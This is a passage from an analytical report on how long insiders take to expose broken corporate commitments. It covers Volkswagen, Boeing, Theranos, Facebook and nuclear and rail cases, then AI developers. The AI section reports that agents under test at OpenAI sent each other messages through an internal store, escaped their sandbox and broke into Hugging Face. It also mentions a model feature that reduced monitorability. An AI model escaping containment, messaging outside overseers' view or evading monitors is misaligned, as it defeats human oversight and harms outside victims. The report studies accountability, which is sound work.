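These engineers asked the right questions and got answers that seemed to settle them, so it would be unfair to treat each question as proof that the engineer who asked it knew the plane was dangerous. The people at the Volkswagen meeting in November 2006 have no such excuse, because staff explained both what the software did and why.

**Trust in the regulator** may also have kept people at Boeing quiet, though no engineer is on record as giving that reason. The FAA had approved the plane, but by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91 certification plans to Boeing. FAA engineers thought MCAS could move the tail by only 0.6 degrees because that was the figure in Boeing's safety analysis. A Boeing engineer could assume the FAA had checked the design, while the FAA assumed Boeing's figures were current. At Volkswagen, the engineers knew the cars had passed only because the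 software deceived the regulators. Theranos staff also had little reason to trust the regulator's checks, since the company had reportedly hidden its devices from inspectors.

**Hope of a repair** is most plausible as a reason for waiting at Boeing, between the two crashes. Soon after the first crash, the company began working on a software change that would make MCAS compare the readings from the plane's two vanes instead of relying on one, activate only once and move the tail less. An engineer who knew about this work might have thought that going to a newspaper would only embarrass the company. The FAA expected to require the change by April 2019, but the second plane crashed in March. Facebook also said it was fixing XCheck, but meanwhile it misled its Oversight Board about the programme. At Volkswagen, the "fixes" offered in 2014 and 2015 were part of the deception, so staff who knew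 the real cause had no such hope.

### What did disclosure achieve?

| | Stopping the harm | Repairing it | Punishing those responsible | Changing the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | Helped to bring about the recalls | About $11 billion for US owners and an emissions fund | A $2.8 billion criminal fine; convictions of managers in Germany | An outside monitor and internal reforms |
| Boeing | The crash stopped the flights | A redesigned MCAS | A 2021 settlement that blamed two technical pilots | A new aviation safety law |
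| Theranos | Contributed to the end of testing | Two years of Edison results withdrawn | Prison for two executives | Enforcement of existing rules |
| Facebook | A quick pause for the children's app, slow changes for teenagers | Little for people already affected | No public action by the securities regulator; large penalties in 2026, partly in cases with other origins | New limits for teenagers and an outside auditor |

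Punishment depended on much more than the insider's evidence. In Volkswagen's plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice, for example, the sentencing guidelines set a minimum criminal fine of $17.1 billion. Prosecutors took off about 20% for the company's cooperation and credited the $11 billion it had agreed to pay owners and the emissions fund, which reduced the fine to $2.8 billion. Volkswagen also faced a separate civil penalty. The company dismissed six people, suspended eight and disciplined three.

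At Theranos, Holmes's punishment was for defrauding investors, not for the harm to patients that Shultz and Cheung had reported.

Boeing's insiders succeeded most clearly in changing the rules. Seven whistleblowers agreed to let the Senate committee name them, and the committee credits five of them with shaping the law Congress passed in December 2020. The law protects manufacturers' employees and requires the FAA to approve the individual Boeing staff who act on the agency's behalf. It also bars the FAA from delegating certain safety decisions until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react.

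The law did not immediately change how the FAA worked. In early 2021 its Seattle office had 25 engineers and technical managers to oversee about 1,500 Boeing engineers. The agency then missed the September 2021 deadline for reviewing whether it had enough staff. The law came too late for the 346 people who died, though it may protect passengers on later aircraft.

### What could only an insider supply?

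Outsiders found the first signs of trouble in three of the four cases. University researchers measured Volkswagen's exhaust, crash investigators read the MAX's flight recorders, and doctors noticed implausible Theranos results. They could see that something had gone wrong but lacked the information to explain it or to show that the company knew.

The flight recorder from the first MAX crash showed that one faulty vane had repeatedly triggered MCAS. Engineers then told The Seattle Times that Boeing's safety analysis understated how far MCAS could move the tail and overlooked the effect of repeated activations. The analysis also rated one kind of MCAS failure as "hazardous". The chance of such a failure must be below one in ten million, and a system in that category typically needs at least two separate inputs, but MCAS had only one. Nobody could have learned from the wreckage that the design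 conflicted with Boeing's own analysis.

At Theranos, employees knew which machine had tested which patient's blood. Johnson disclosed a single fact at Volkswagen, but it was enough to show that the company's technical excuses were false.

Proof of what managers knew usually came later, when authorities could demand documents. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure received about 600,000 pages from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others. *Boeing Discloses ‘Very Disturbing’ Messages on Max to FAA* (Levin, 2019) reports that in December 2019 Boeing itself gave the FAA some of the most damaging messages between its employees. An insider who could describe the fault and say where to look would often have given investigators enough to begin.

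Relying on investigators to find the documents is risky, though, because employees may destroy them first, as they did at Volkswagen. Haugen copied Facebook's research before the company knew anyone was collecting it.

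## Are these four cases typical?

Volkswagen, Boeing, Theranos and Facebook are well documented because the harm was large and the truth came out late. If an engineer reports a fault and a manager fixes it within days, no court or newspaper reconstructs who knew what. A breach that nobody exposes leaves no public record either. So we can't infer from these four cases how long insiders usually take to speak up.

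Economists who study fraud have the same problem. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, point out that their sample leaves out frauds that nobody caught and frauds caught too early to become public. Omitting the early catches makes the typical delay look too long, and omitting the uncaught frauds has the opposite effect.

### How fame inflates the delay

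The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) regularly asks its members about frauds they have investigated. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, which members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. It groups the cases by how long the fraud ran before detection, and the longer frauds cost much more.

If a fraud's chance of becoming famous is proportional to the money lost, we can estimate which frauds the public would hear about by multiplying the number in each group by the group's median loss. I calculated the last column of the table, which adds up to 101 because of rounding.

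| Time before detection | Out of 100 frauds | Median loss | Out of 100 famous frauds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | 33 | $40,000 | 7 |
| 7 to 12 months | 23 | $100,000 | 12 |
| 13 to 18 months | 9 | $150,000 | 7 |
| 19 to 24 months | 13 | $168,000 | 11 |
| 25 to 36 months | 9 | $250,000 | 11 |
| 37 to 48 months | 4 | $429,000 | 9 |
| 49 to 60 months | 4 | $800,000 | 16 |
| More than 60 months | 5 | $1,115,000 | 28 |

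Frauds that ran for more than five years make up 5% of all the cases but 28% of the famous ones. The average delay is about 18 months for all the cases and about 41 months for the famous ones, if we use the middle of each range and assume six years for the longest group. Both columns describe the same frauds, so the difference comes only from how likely we are to hear about them.

Fame depends on more than money, and losses vary widely within each group. But the effect is probably at least as strong for safety breaches, because the public is far more likely to hear about a faulty aircraft system after a crash than before one.

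### How long do ordinary frauds last?

The median fraud in the ACFE's data ran for 12 months. Measured the same way, from the start of the breach to its exposure, Theranos's patient testing ran for about two years and Volkswagen's American sales for about seven. Theranos therefore took longer to expose than most ordinary frauds, though not extraordinarily long, while Volkswagen was among the slowest 5%.

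This measure differs from the disclosure lag because the ACFE counts from the start of the fraud, usually until the employer discovers it. For much of that time, the thief may have been the only person who knew about the fraud.

Most of the cases are also thefts from an employer, such as false invoices or stolen stock. Falsified company accounts, which are closer to what happened at Theranos, made up only 6% of the cases and ran for a median of 24 months. Frauds by owners and executives lasted 23 months, compared with 8 months for those by ordinary employees. Senior people can hide fraud better, and their subordinates have more to fear from reporting them. The four companies' breaches all involved managers or senior specialists, so we should expect a delay longer than the 12-month median.

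Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as the next most common method. Employees provided 55% of those tips, so they exposed roughly a quarter of all the cases. Most of these employees probably never appeared in a newspaper.

### Who exposes large corporate frauds?

Dyck and colleagues studied companies closer in size to the four in this report. They started with 2,171 lawsuits that shareholders filed against US companies between 1996 and 2004, then kept only those against large domestic companies and removed any that looked frivolous. That left 216 alleged frauds. Nearly all such suits end in settlements without an admission of guilt, so some of these may have been gross negligence or honest mistakes. The researchers read about 800 news articles per case to work out who first exposed the problem.

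The company's own management or board exposed 64 of the 216 cases. Employees exposed 26 of the other 152, or 17%, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5%, the media and industry regulators 13% each, and the Securities and Exchange Commission less than 7%.

When Dyck and colleagues gave more weight to cases with larger settlements and fines, the media's share rose to nearly 24%, while the employees' share hardly changed. Journalists concentrate on the biggest scandals. Newspapers were central at Theranos, Facebook and Boeing, so someone who knew only those three cases would overestimate how often an insider needs a reporter.

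The researchers also credited each exposure only to the person or organisation that started the events that led to it. They credited a regional edition of The Wall Street Journal with exposing Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee the media called the whistleblower. By that test, Stuart Johnson would not get credit for exposing Volkswagen, because university researchers had already measured the exhaust.

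In an earlier version of the data, which contained 230 cases, frauds that employees exposed had run for a median of about 21 months, compared with about nine for those that financial analysts caught. That version counted no fraud as lasting more than three years. The gap doesn't prove that employees are slow, because analysts work from published figures and may catch the more obvious frauds first, leaving the better-hidden ones to people inside.

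### How many frauds does nobody catch?

The same economists used the collapse of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, to estimate how many frauds stay hidden. About a fifth of large listed US companies had used Andersen. After the Enron scandal, these companies had to find new auditors and faced suspicion from investors and journalists. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) compares how often older frauds then came to light at these companies and at others.

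If fraud had been equally common in both groups, any difference in how often it was found would come from the extra scrutiny. Suppose investigators found old frauds at 3% of Andersen's former clients but 1% of other companies. Ordinary scrutiny would then catch at most a third of frauds, and possibly less, because even the extra scrutiny would miss some.

Their best estimate was about one-third, with a 95% interval from 24% to 45%. This assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies, which earlier studies of accounting corrections support. The estimate also depends on the definition of fraud. It was 52% for cases in which the Securities and Exchange Commission took formal action over a company's accounts.

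If two frauds stay hidden for each one caught, the typical fraud is never exposed, and the median of 12 months describes only the minority that came to light. The same may be true of safety breaches, though nobody has a comparable estimate for them.

Financial fraud is an imperfect guide to safety breaches for two reasons. Missing money leaves a gap in the accounts, which the law requires auditors to examine, but no auditor would have noticed the steering-wheel check in Volkswagen's software. Theft also costs the company money, so most managers want to hear about it, whereas skipping a safety test saves the company money. Both differences should make safety breaches take longer to come out.

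On the other hand, an embezzler can work alone, but building a defeat device takes a team and a lot of paperwork. Someone who could report a safety breach therefore often knows about it early.

The harm also builds up differently. In the ACFE's data, a typical fraud costs about $9,400 more for each month it continues, so stopping it sooner always saves money. When the harm is sudden, as in a plane crash, stopping the misconduct sooner may not reduce the harm.

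### Millstone: reactors shut without an accident

George Galatis was an engineer at Northeast Utilities, which ran three nuclear reactors at Millstone in Connecticut. In March 1992 he was ordering a replacement part for the system that cooled the used-fuel pool at the oldest reactor, Unit 1. He needed to know how much heat the system had to remove. According to Time's *Nuclear Warriors*, the safety report didn't contain an analysis of what the plant was actually doing.

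Used fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, though less each day. Millstone's safety report assumed the plant would wait 150 hours before moving part of the fuel into the pool, and 250 hours before moving all of it. Operators often started much sooner. Time reported that Galatis later found logs showing they had once started after 65 hours.

In June 1992 Galatis described the problem in a memo, and three months later he filed an internal notice of violation. A consultant brought in at his request agreed that the company had not properly analysed the risk. It later warned that if the main cooling failed, the pool could reach 216°F (102°C), hot enough to boil.

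Galatis had good reason to expect trouble if he persisted. Time reported that about two dozen Millstone employees had said in recent years that the company fired or demoted them for raising safety concerns. He had watched one of those cases.

The company told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) about the problem in October 1993, but left out the dates of at least seven refuellings in which workers had moved the fuel early. The NRC treated the matter as minor. Galatis eventually went to the NRC himself, and its investigators opened a case in May 1994. On 21 August 1995 he and a citizens' group filed a formal petition.

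His disclosure lag was therefore about 26 months if his complaint prompted the investigation, or 41 months if we count only the petition. Both are longer than Tyler Shultz's six months at Theranos, so Millstone counts as an early disclosure only because no accident had happened yet.

Galatis had asked the NRC to refuse Northeast Utilities' application to change its licence so that it could routinely move all the fuel. In its first decision, on 9 November 1995, the agency approved the change after checking the plant's design and cooling calculations. But its inspector general was also investigating, and in December reported that the company might have violated its licence. The agency then asked the company to explain under oath how it would obey its licence in future, as Taylor (1996) told the NRC's commissioners in *Staff Actions Regarding Operation of Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit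 1*. It also planned a team inspection of how the station dealt with faulty equipment.

By the spring of 1996 all three reactors were shut. The NRC never suspended the licence, but the repairs cost at least $1 billion, according to Christianity Today. Unit 3 restarted in July 1998 and Unit 2 in 1999, but Unit 1 never restarted.

The NRC's *Notice of Violation and Exercise of Enforcement Discretion* (1999) gives reasons to doubt that Galatis prevented an accident. Early fuel moves took place in most refuellings between 1974 and 1991, but the pool never got hotter than its design limit because operators also used a second cooling system. They had no written procedures for this, and the pool's heat exchangers would not have been enough on their own. The NRC concluded that there were "no actual safety consequences". It also cited no early move after April 1991, so the practice had apparently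 stopped before Galatis discovered it.

Moving all the fuel at once was also allowed. The breach concerned when the plant did it and what the company had told the regulator. The long shutdown resulted from wider failures in Millstone's maintenance and management, for which the NRC fined the company $2.1 million in 1997. As at Theranos, investigators responding to a specific complaint found more serious problems.

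Galatis left in 1996 with a severance agreement. His case is one of the 216 alleged frauds in the sample, and Dyck and colleagues quote him on going public: "If I had it to do over again, I wouldn't."

### Susquehanna: a valid warning without an order

Two other engineers, David Lochbaum and Donald Prevatte, reported a similar weakness in fuel-pool cooling at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania. They told the NRC, lobbied members of Congress and presented their case to the agency's staff. The NRC conceded that some of their points were valid. In 1993 it sent a notice to the operators of the 35 US reactors that shared Susquehanna's design, including Millstone 1, but didn't require them to do anything, according to Time.

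The NRC had received a warning about this type of fuel pool before Galatis filed his petition. It had also known since a 1988 meeting with the company that Millstone moved all its fuel at once. Galatis added evidence that one plant had departed from its own safety report. An inspector could check this by comparing the times in the operators' logs with two numbers in the report.

### Bay Area Rapid Transit: a warning before the first passengers

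The Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), a new railway around San Francisco, was designed to run its trains automatically. Three of its engineers, Holger Hjortsvang, Robert Bruder and Max Blankenzee, thought that the contractor had not tested the control system properly. After their managers failed to act, they took their concerns to members of BART's board in late 1971. One director helped bring the matter to the press in January 1972, eight months before BART carried its first passengers.

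The BART engineers' warning was better timed than any at the four companies, but it still failed. The board backed its managers in February, and BART dismissed all three engineers in March. An engineers' society took up the case, and the state legislature's analyst began to investigate, but the railway opened on 11 September, before the analyst had reported.

On 2 October a train failed to slow down at Fremont, the end of the line, and ran off the track, injuring a few people. A faulty electronic component had turned a command to slow down into a command to speed up. The engineers had criticised the testing and reliability of the whole control system but, as far as is known, had not singled out this component. Better testing might have revealed the fault, but their warning didn't give an outsider one specific thing to check. The engineers sued BART and later settled out of court.

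### Why did one warning lead to a shutdown?

Millstone had a written rule with numbers in it, a hazard that one engineer could demonstrate from documents, and a regulator that could keep the reactors shut. At Susquehanna the regulator had the same powers, but it treated the problem as a weakness in the design and ordered no repairs. The BART engineers asked people to trust their judgement that the testing was inadequate, and their managers disagreed. No outside authority delayed the railway's opening to find out who was right.

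Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and Volkswagen shows the limits of this one. All three conditions held there too, and they made Johnson's disclosure effective within weeks, but they had not led anyone to speak during the previous nine years. Theranos also had written rules and a regulator that could close its laboratory, yet an inspection came only about eighteen months after the first complaint.

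Millstone has its own selection problem, because Galatis is known largely through a magazine article. If Northeast Utilities had acted properly on his memo in June 1992, the problem would have reached the regulator within weeks, and hardly anyone would know his name.

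## What have insiders at AI companies revealed so far, and how soon?

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" (compute means computing power). Ten months later Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned and wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

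### The missing computing power

Six people familiar with OpenAI's Superalignment team said it never received anything close to the computing power it was promised, according to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). OpenAI allocated computing power every quarter, and the team's share stayed far below 20%. Researchers could request extra chips between budget meetings, but executives routinely turned this team down. Five of the sources said the shortage worsened after November 2023, when OpenAI's board tried and failed to remove Sam Altman, the chief executive. Ilya Sutskever, who co-led the team, had voted to remove him. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start.

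Whether OpenAI broke the promise depends on how the 20% was meant to be counted, and one source said nobody had ever told the team. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, so that it owed the team 20 units by July 2027. At an even pace, the team should have received about four units by May 2024. But if OpenAI meant to deliver most of it in the final year, the team could have received less than one unit by then and the company would still have been on schedule.

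OpenAI weakened that defence by dissolving the team in the week Leike left, because the team could then no longer receive a large final instalment. The company could still argue that safety research elsewhere counts. It did not answer Kahn's questions. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike publicly and said that safety work had to match the stakes of each new model.

The disclosure lag was at most ten months, or about six if staff understood the problem only after the fight over Altman. The shortage of computing power had injured nobody, but it had kept the team from doing some of its more ambitious research, and the disclosure did not reverse it.

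### Exit agreements, a trial in India and hurried tests

Kahn's sources stayed anonymous partly because they feared losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI required departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that this clause existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose their shares.

The news site Vox revealed these terms in May 2024. Within days Altman said he had not known about the clause, was embarrassed by it and was having it changed. He also said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. The disclosure lag is unknown, because everyone who had signed knew about the clause but could not safely mention it. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from going to regulators. OpenAI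 said its policies protected employees' right to do so.

In June, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left OpenAI that spring, told The New York Times that in late 2022 Microsoft had tried out an early version of GPT-4 on users in India without the approval of a safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it and said the board had later approved the trial.

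The India trial is the clearest of the 2024 cases because whether the board approved it is a yes-or-no question, and Microsoft eventually admitted that the board had not. But the approval rule seems to have been a private arrangement between two companies, so breaking it may not be a breach in the sense used here. Kokotajlo spoke out roughly 18 months after the trial, when GPT-4 had been on general release for more than a year.

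Employees spoke sooner about GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. Two months later, The Washington Post reported their complaint that the company had rushed the safety tests to meet the launch date. The Verge's *OpenAI is plagued by safety concerns* described this as one of a growing number of safety claims by employees. OpenAI said that the launch had been stressful but that it had not cut corners. It had promised the White House that it would test new models before release, and it did test GPT-4o. The pledge set no minimum time for testing, so the employees were describing poor work rather than a clearly broken promise.

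OpenAI had also dismissed two researchers that spring, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that it was unclear what they had leaked. In June Aschenbrenner gave his own version, which thezvi's *OpenAI #8* presents as only his. He said he had shown three outside researchers a document about safety planning, after removing what he considered sensitive. He had earlier annoyed executives by sending board members a memo about weak security. OpenAI said his concerns had not led to his dismissal and disputed his description of its security.

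### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could exploit software flaws. The models ran as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the internet. OpenAI also disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

The agents got out through Artifactory, an internal store of software. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that agents had begun using the store in May to send each other messages. In early July they compromised it and caused an outage. They then exploited a separate, previously unknown flaw in it to reach the internet and break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI described this as an unintended result of the agents' attempts to solve the test.

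OpenAI therefore had signs of trouble for weeks. It missed some and failed to act on others, according to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026).

The public first heard about the attack from its victim, Hugging Face, which announced on 16 July that it had suffered an unusually automated attack. It had gone to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. OpenAI came forward on 21 July. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, judged the breach serious but its immediate consequences limited. Other organisations may have been affected earlier. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, believes that OpenAI's agents edited its sites without approval and sent traffic that may have contributed to a partial outage in May.

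The two employees' e-mails to executives about poor monitoring became public only on 29 September, when The New York Times reported them. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the article's opening, according to which the employees said that no additional security measures followed. The article dated the e-mails "months" before the break-in. If that means at least two months, the employees had written by about mid-May, more than four months before the public learned of it.

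By then OpenAI had already published a plan to restrict its research network, test its own defences regularly and monitor the agents' written reasoning. So the break-in prompted these changes, and the e-mails came out too late to influence them. But Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, expects the e-mails to feature prominently if anyone sues.

OpenAI employees raised security concerns with senior leaders and the board even before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, according to five people cited in Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026). The employees thought that outsiders, including foreign governments, could easily get hold of sensitive information. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

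Reuters published this in November 2026, about four years after the warning. But Aschenbrenner had publicly made a similar complaint in June 2024, which shortens the gap between warning and disclosure to about a year and a half. The Reuters report came after OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room, though nobody has publicly linked the device to the weaknesses that the employees described. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI had begun to change its approach.

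### Had OpenAI passed its own danger threshold?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous abilities, has two risk levels, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-defended real systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

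Four days after OpenAI described the break-in, several safety experts said publicly that the models seemed to have crossed this line. They based this on comparing the company's policy with its account of the incident, and had no inside information. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought the unreleased model met the definition. So did Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group The Midas Project, on what he called a plain reading.

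According to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, Johnston also saw how OpenAI might disagree. The policy refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and the agents may not have found the most severe kind, which gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system. OpenAI did not say whether the models had reached Critical, but told Nolan it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers.

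An insider could help settle this by revealing how OpenAI's safety group classified the research model and whether work on it continued, but apparently no one has. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit*, OpenAI later said it could not rule out that another model, Astra, posed the highest level of cybersecurity risk. OpenAI moved some of Astra's testing into more isolated environments and began considering tighter limits on who could use its most powerful abilities.

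### Three dismissals in October 2026

On 1 October OpenAI confirmed that it had parted ways with three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).

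Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. He says the company told him in person, without giving details, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

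Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, so that people can still follow how a model reaches its decisions. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he says OpenAI told him on the exit call that he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing the company's intellectual property. Korbak and colleagues say in their joint letter that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, and that he understood senior people at OpenAI to support the work.

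Wang's case is different. She says OpenAI's reason was that she had opened an executive's e-mail. The company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting work, and the IT department had not removed it when she asked. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI denies punishing the three for speaking up. In an internal memo, a research leader praised their work and said the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. A spokesperson described a pattern of misconduct that went beyond contact with an outside evaluator. But when TechCrunch asked which policies the three had broken, the company did not say, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). METR declined to comment.

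OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three shared, who received it beyond the evaluator, or whether it harmed anyone. It's also unclear whether any of it concerned a broken commitment. If it did, METR may have learned during the summer of a breach that the public still doesn't know about. Otherwise, there was no breach to reveal and no lag to measure, though the episode still shows how a company treats contact with outsiders.

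The three also deny leaking a 1 September story in The Information about a technique in Astra that might make the model harder to monitor. They say the article damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. Their letter adds that Korbak had been looking for the cause of a drop in the monitorability of Astra-class models. The drop counts as an unwelcome finding. OpenAI's leaders had said they wanted to avoid a race towards models nobody can monitor, which is weaker than promising not to build one.

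The three researchers asked OpenAI to keep its September promise to give outside evaluators employee-like access, and OpenAI said it would.

### Resignations and general warnings

David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned around the same time. In an essay for The Atlantic he called the company's culture "broken", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He argued that OpenAI's trial-and-error approach guarantees periodic failures, and that these failures are growing as the systems become more capable. In three and a half years he had not met a colleague with experience of keeping aeroplanes or nuclear reactors safe.

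OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary, and that it was strengthening the security of its testing. Robinson had hired a public relations firm but said the decision to speak was his alone.

The passages of Robinson's essay that reached the wider press do not name a promise, a date or a document that an inspector could check, though the essay is well informed and he may be right. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* raised this problem in its title in June 2024, when current and former employees published their letter on the right to warn. Platformer compared their situation with Frances Haugen's at Facebook, where executives had also lost interest in the teams that worked on safety, but unlike them, Haugen had brought thousands of pages of documents with her.

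Many other insiders have given similar warnings. Kokotajlo, who called the race to build human-level AI "reckless", told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI staff had become less free to publish research on the risks. OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record and welcomed debate. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that the economist Tom Cunningham made a related complaint about economic research when he left, and that OpenAI denied this too. In February 2026 another researcher resigned over plans to put advertising in ChatGPT, which she thought could manipulate users. That July more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies, 394 of them at OpenAI, signed a letter calling for a slower pace.

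Some disputes are about why a person left. OpenAI fired a safety executive early in 2026 after she opposed a plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false", KFGO reported. Outsiders can't tell which account is right.

Reorganisations are weak evidence too. The Next Web counts three safety-related teams that OpenAI dissolved between May 2024 and February 2026. A company that dissolves a team may have abandoned the work or moved the same people elsewhere. In August 2026 the technology site Engadget reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, then apologised after OpenAI replied that only the team's head had changed (Engadget, *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team*, 2026).

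One group did speak before the event it feared. In April 2025 former OpenAI employees joined a letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the company from restructuring in a way that would weaken its nonprofit parent. According to Fortune, they argued that the plan contradicted the certificate of incorporation. The following month OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. The attorneys general were already examining the plan, and other critics also opposed it, so the former employees deserve only part of the credit. It also helped that a restructuring needs public filings and official consent, and that everyone could see it coming.

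### Breaches that needed no insider

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first that it rated High for cybersecurity risk. Under OpenAI's framework, that rating called for safeguards against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work. Within about a week, The Midas Project said that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards. If so, OpenAI had probably broken California's SB 53.

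OpenAI disputes this, saying the safeguards apply only if a model combines High cybersecurity risk with the ability to work alone for long periods, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown in tests. It also conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The company had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. California's attorney general would not say whether the state was investigating.

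This public warning was better timed than any of the insiders' disclosures about OpenAI's safeguards. It named a missing protection five months before the Hugging Face break-in, in which agents worked alone for days. "So where are the safeguards now," Johnston asked in July. The break-in involved newer models, and nobody has shown that the safeguards would have stopped it. Still, the complaint had been online since February and had no visible effect.

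Academics also needed no insider to score companies on their White House pledges, but their work appeared two years after the first pledges. Anthropic itself announced that it was dropping its promise to pause.

The table covers the episodes in which someone pointed to a specific commitment or rule. For the first five, the time starts when someone inside the company likely first knew.

| Episode | Commitment or rule | Clearly broken? | Who revealed it first | Time to disclosure | Harm by then | What changed |
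|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of computing power | Public promise by OpenAI | Probably, but vaguely worded | Jan Leike, then anonymous sources | 6 to 10 months | Lost research | Nothing; the team had gone |
| Exit agreements | Possibly securities rules | Unsettled | Vox | Unknown | Former staff silenced | OpenAI promised new terms within days |
| GPT-4 trial in India | Approval by a joint safety board | Yes, but apparently a private rule | Daniel Kokotajlo | About 18 months | None known | Approval had already followed |
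| GPT-4o tests | White House pledge to test | No | Anonymous employees | About 2 months | None known | Nothing visible |
| Monitoring before the break-in | Safeguards in OpenAI's framework | Disputed | Hugging Face (the attack); two employees (the warnings) | Over 4 months for the warnings | Yes | Tighter security, because of the attack |
| Critical threshold | OpenAI's promise to halt development | Disputed | Outside experts | 4 days after OpenAI's account | Yes | More isolated testing of a later model |
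| GPT-5.3-Codex safeguards | OpenAI's framework, under SB 53 | Disputed | The Midas Project | About a week after release | None known | Nothing visible |
| White House pledges | Eight voluntary pledges | Often impossible to tell | Academics | About 2 years after the first pledges | None known | Nothing visible |
| Pause pledge | Anthropic's own policy | No, openly withdrawn | Anthropic | None | None known | A new policy |

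Comparing the AI insiders' short lags with Volkswagen's 111 months is misleading, because the short lags come only from breaches that have already surfaced. The White House pledges and the 20% promise date from July 2023, so in December 2026 nobody can have concealed a breach of them for more than 41 months. An employee who discovered one in the first month and kept quiet for as long as Volkswagen's staff did would speak in October 2032.

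### Google, xAI, Anthropic and Meta

Every insider disclosure in the table concerns OpenAI or its partner Microsoft. That doesn't mean other developers keep their promises better. Reporters pursue OpenAI's staff more eagerly because it is the best-known developer, and each departure makes the next one easier to report.

Outsiders could see the best-known lapses at Google and xAI. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published the model's safety document about three weeks later, although it had pledged to report on major new models. Google called the March release experimental. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and said it would finish it within three months. The Midas Project noticed in May that the deadline had passed, and xAI published the final version in August.

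Anthropic itself disclosed in October 2024 that it had completed some of the tests its policy required a few days late. According to NPR, the Hugging Face break-in later contributed to the resignation of one of its researchers, but the researcher's warnings were about where the technology was heading.

Meta's case did depend on an internal document. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of Meta's rules for its chatbots, which allowed them to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and called the passages a mistake. It had removed them after the reporter asked about the document, before the article appeared. Meta only had to change a few lines of a rulebook, whereas OpenAI would have had to take chips away from other projects to keep its promise to Leike's team.

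## Would exposure of an AI developer's broken commitment come before or after harm?

Exposure prevents harm only if someone reveals the broken commitment, and someone else acts on the information, before anyone gets hurt. A short formula relates the chance of this to the time each step takes.

### A race between disclosure and harm

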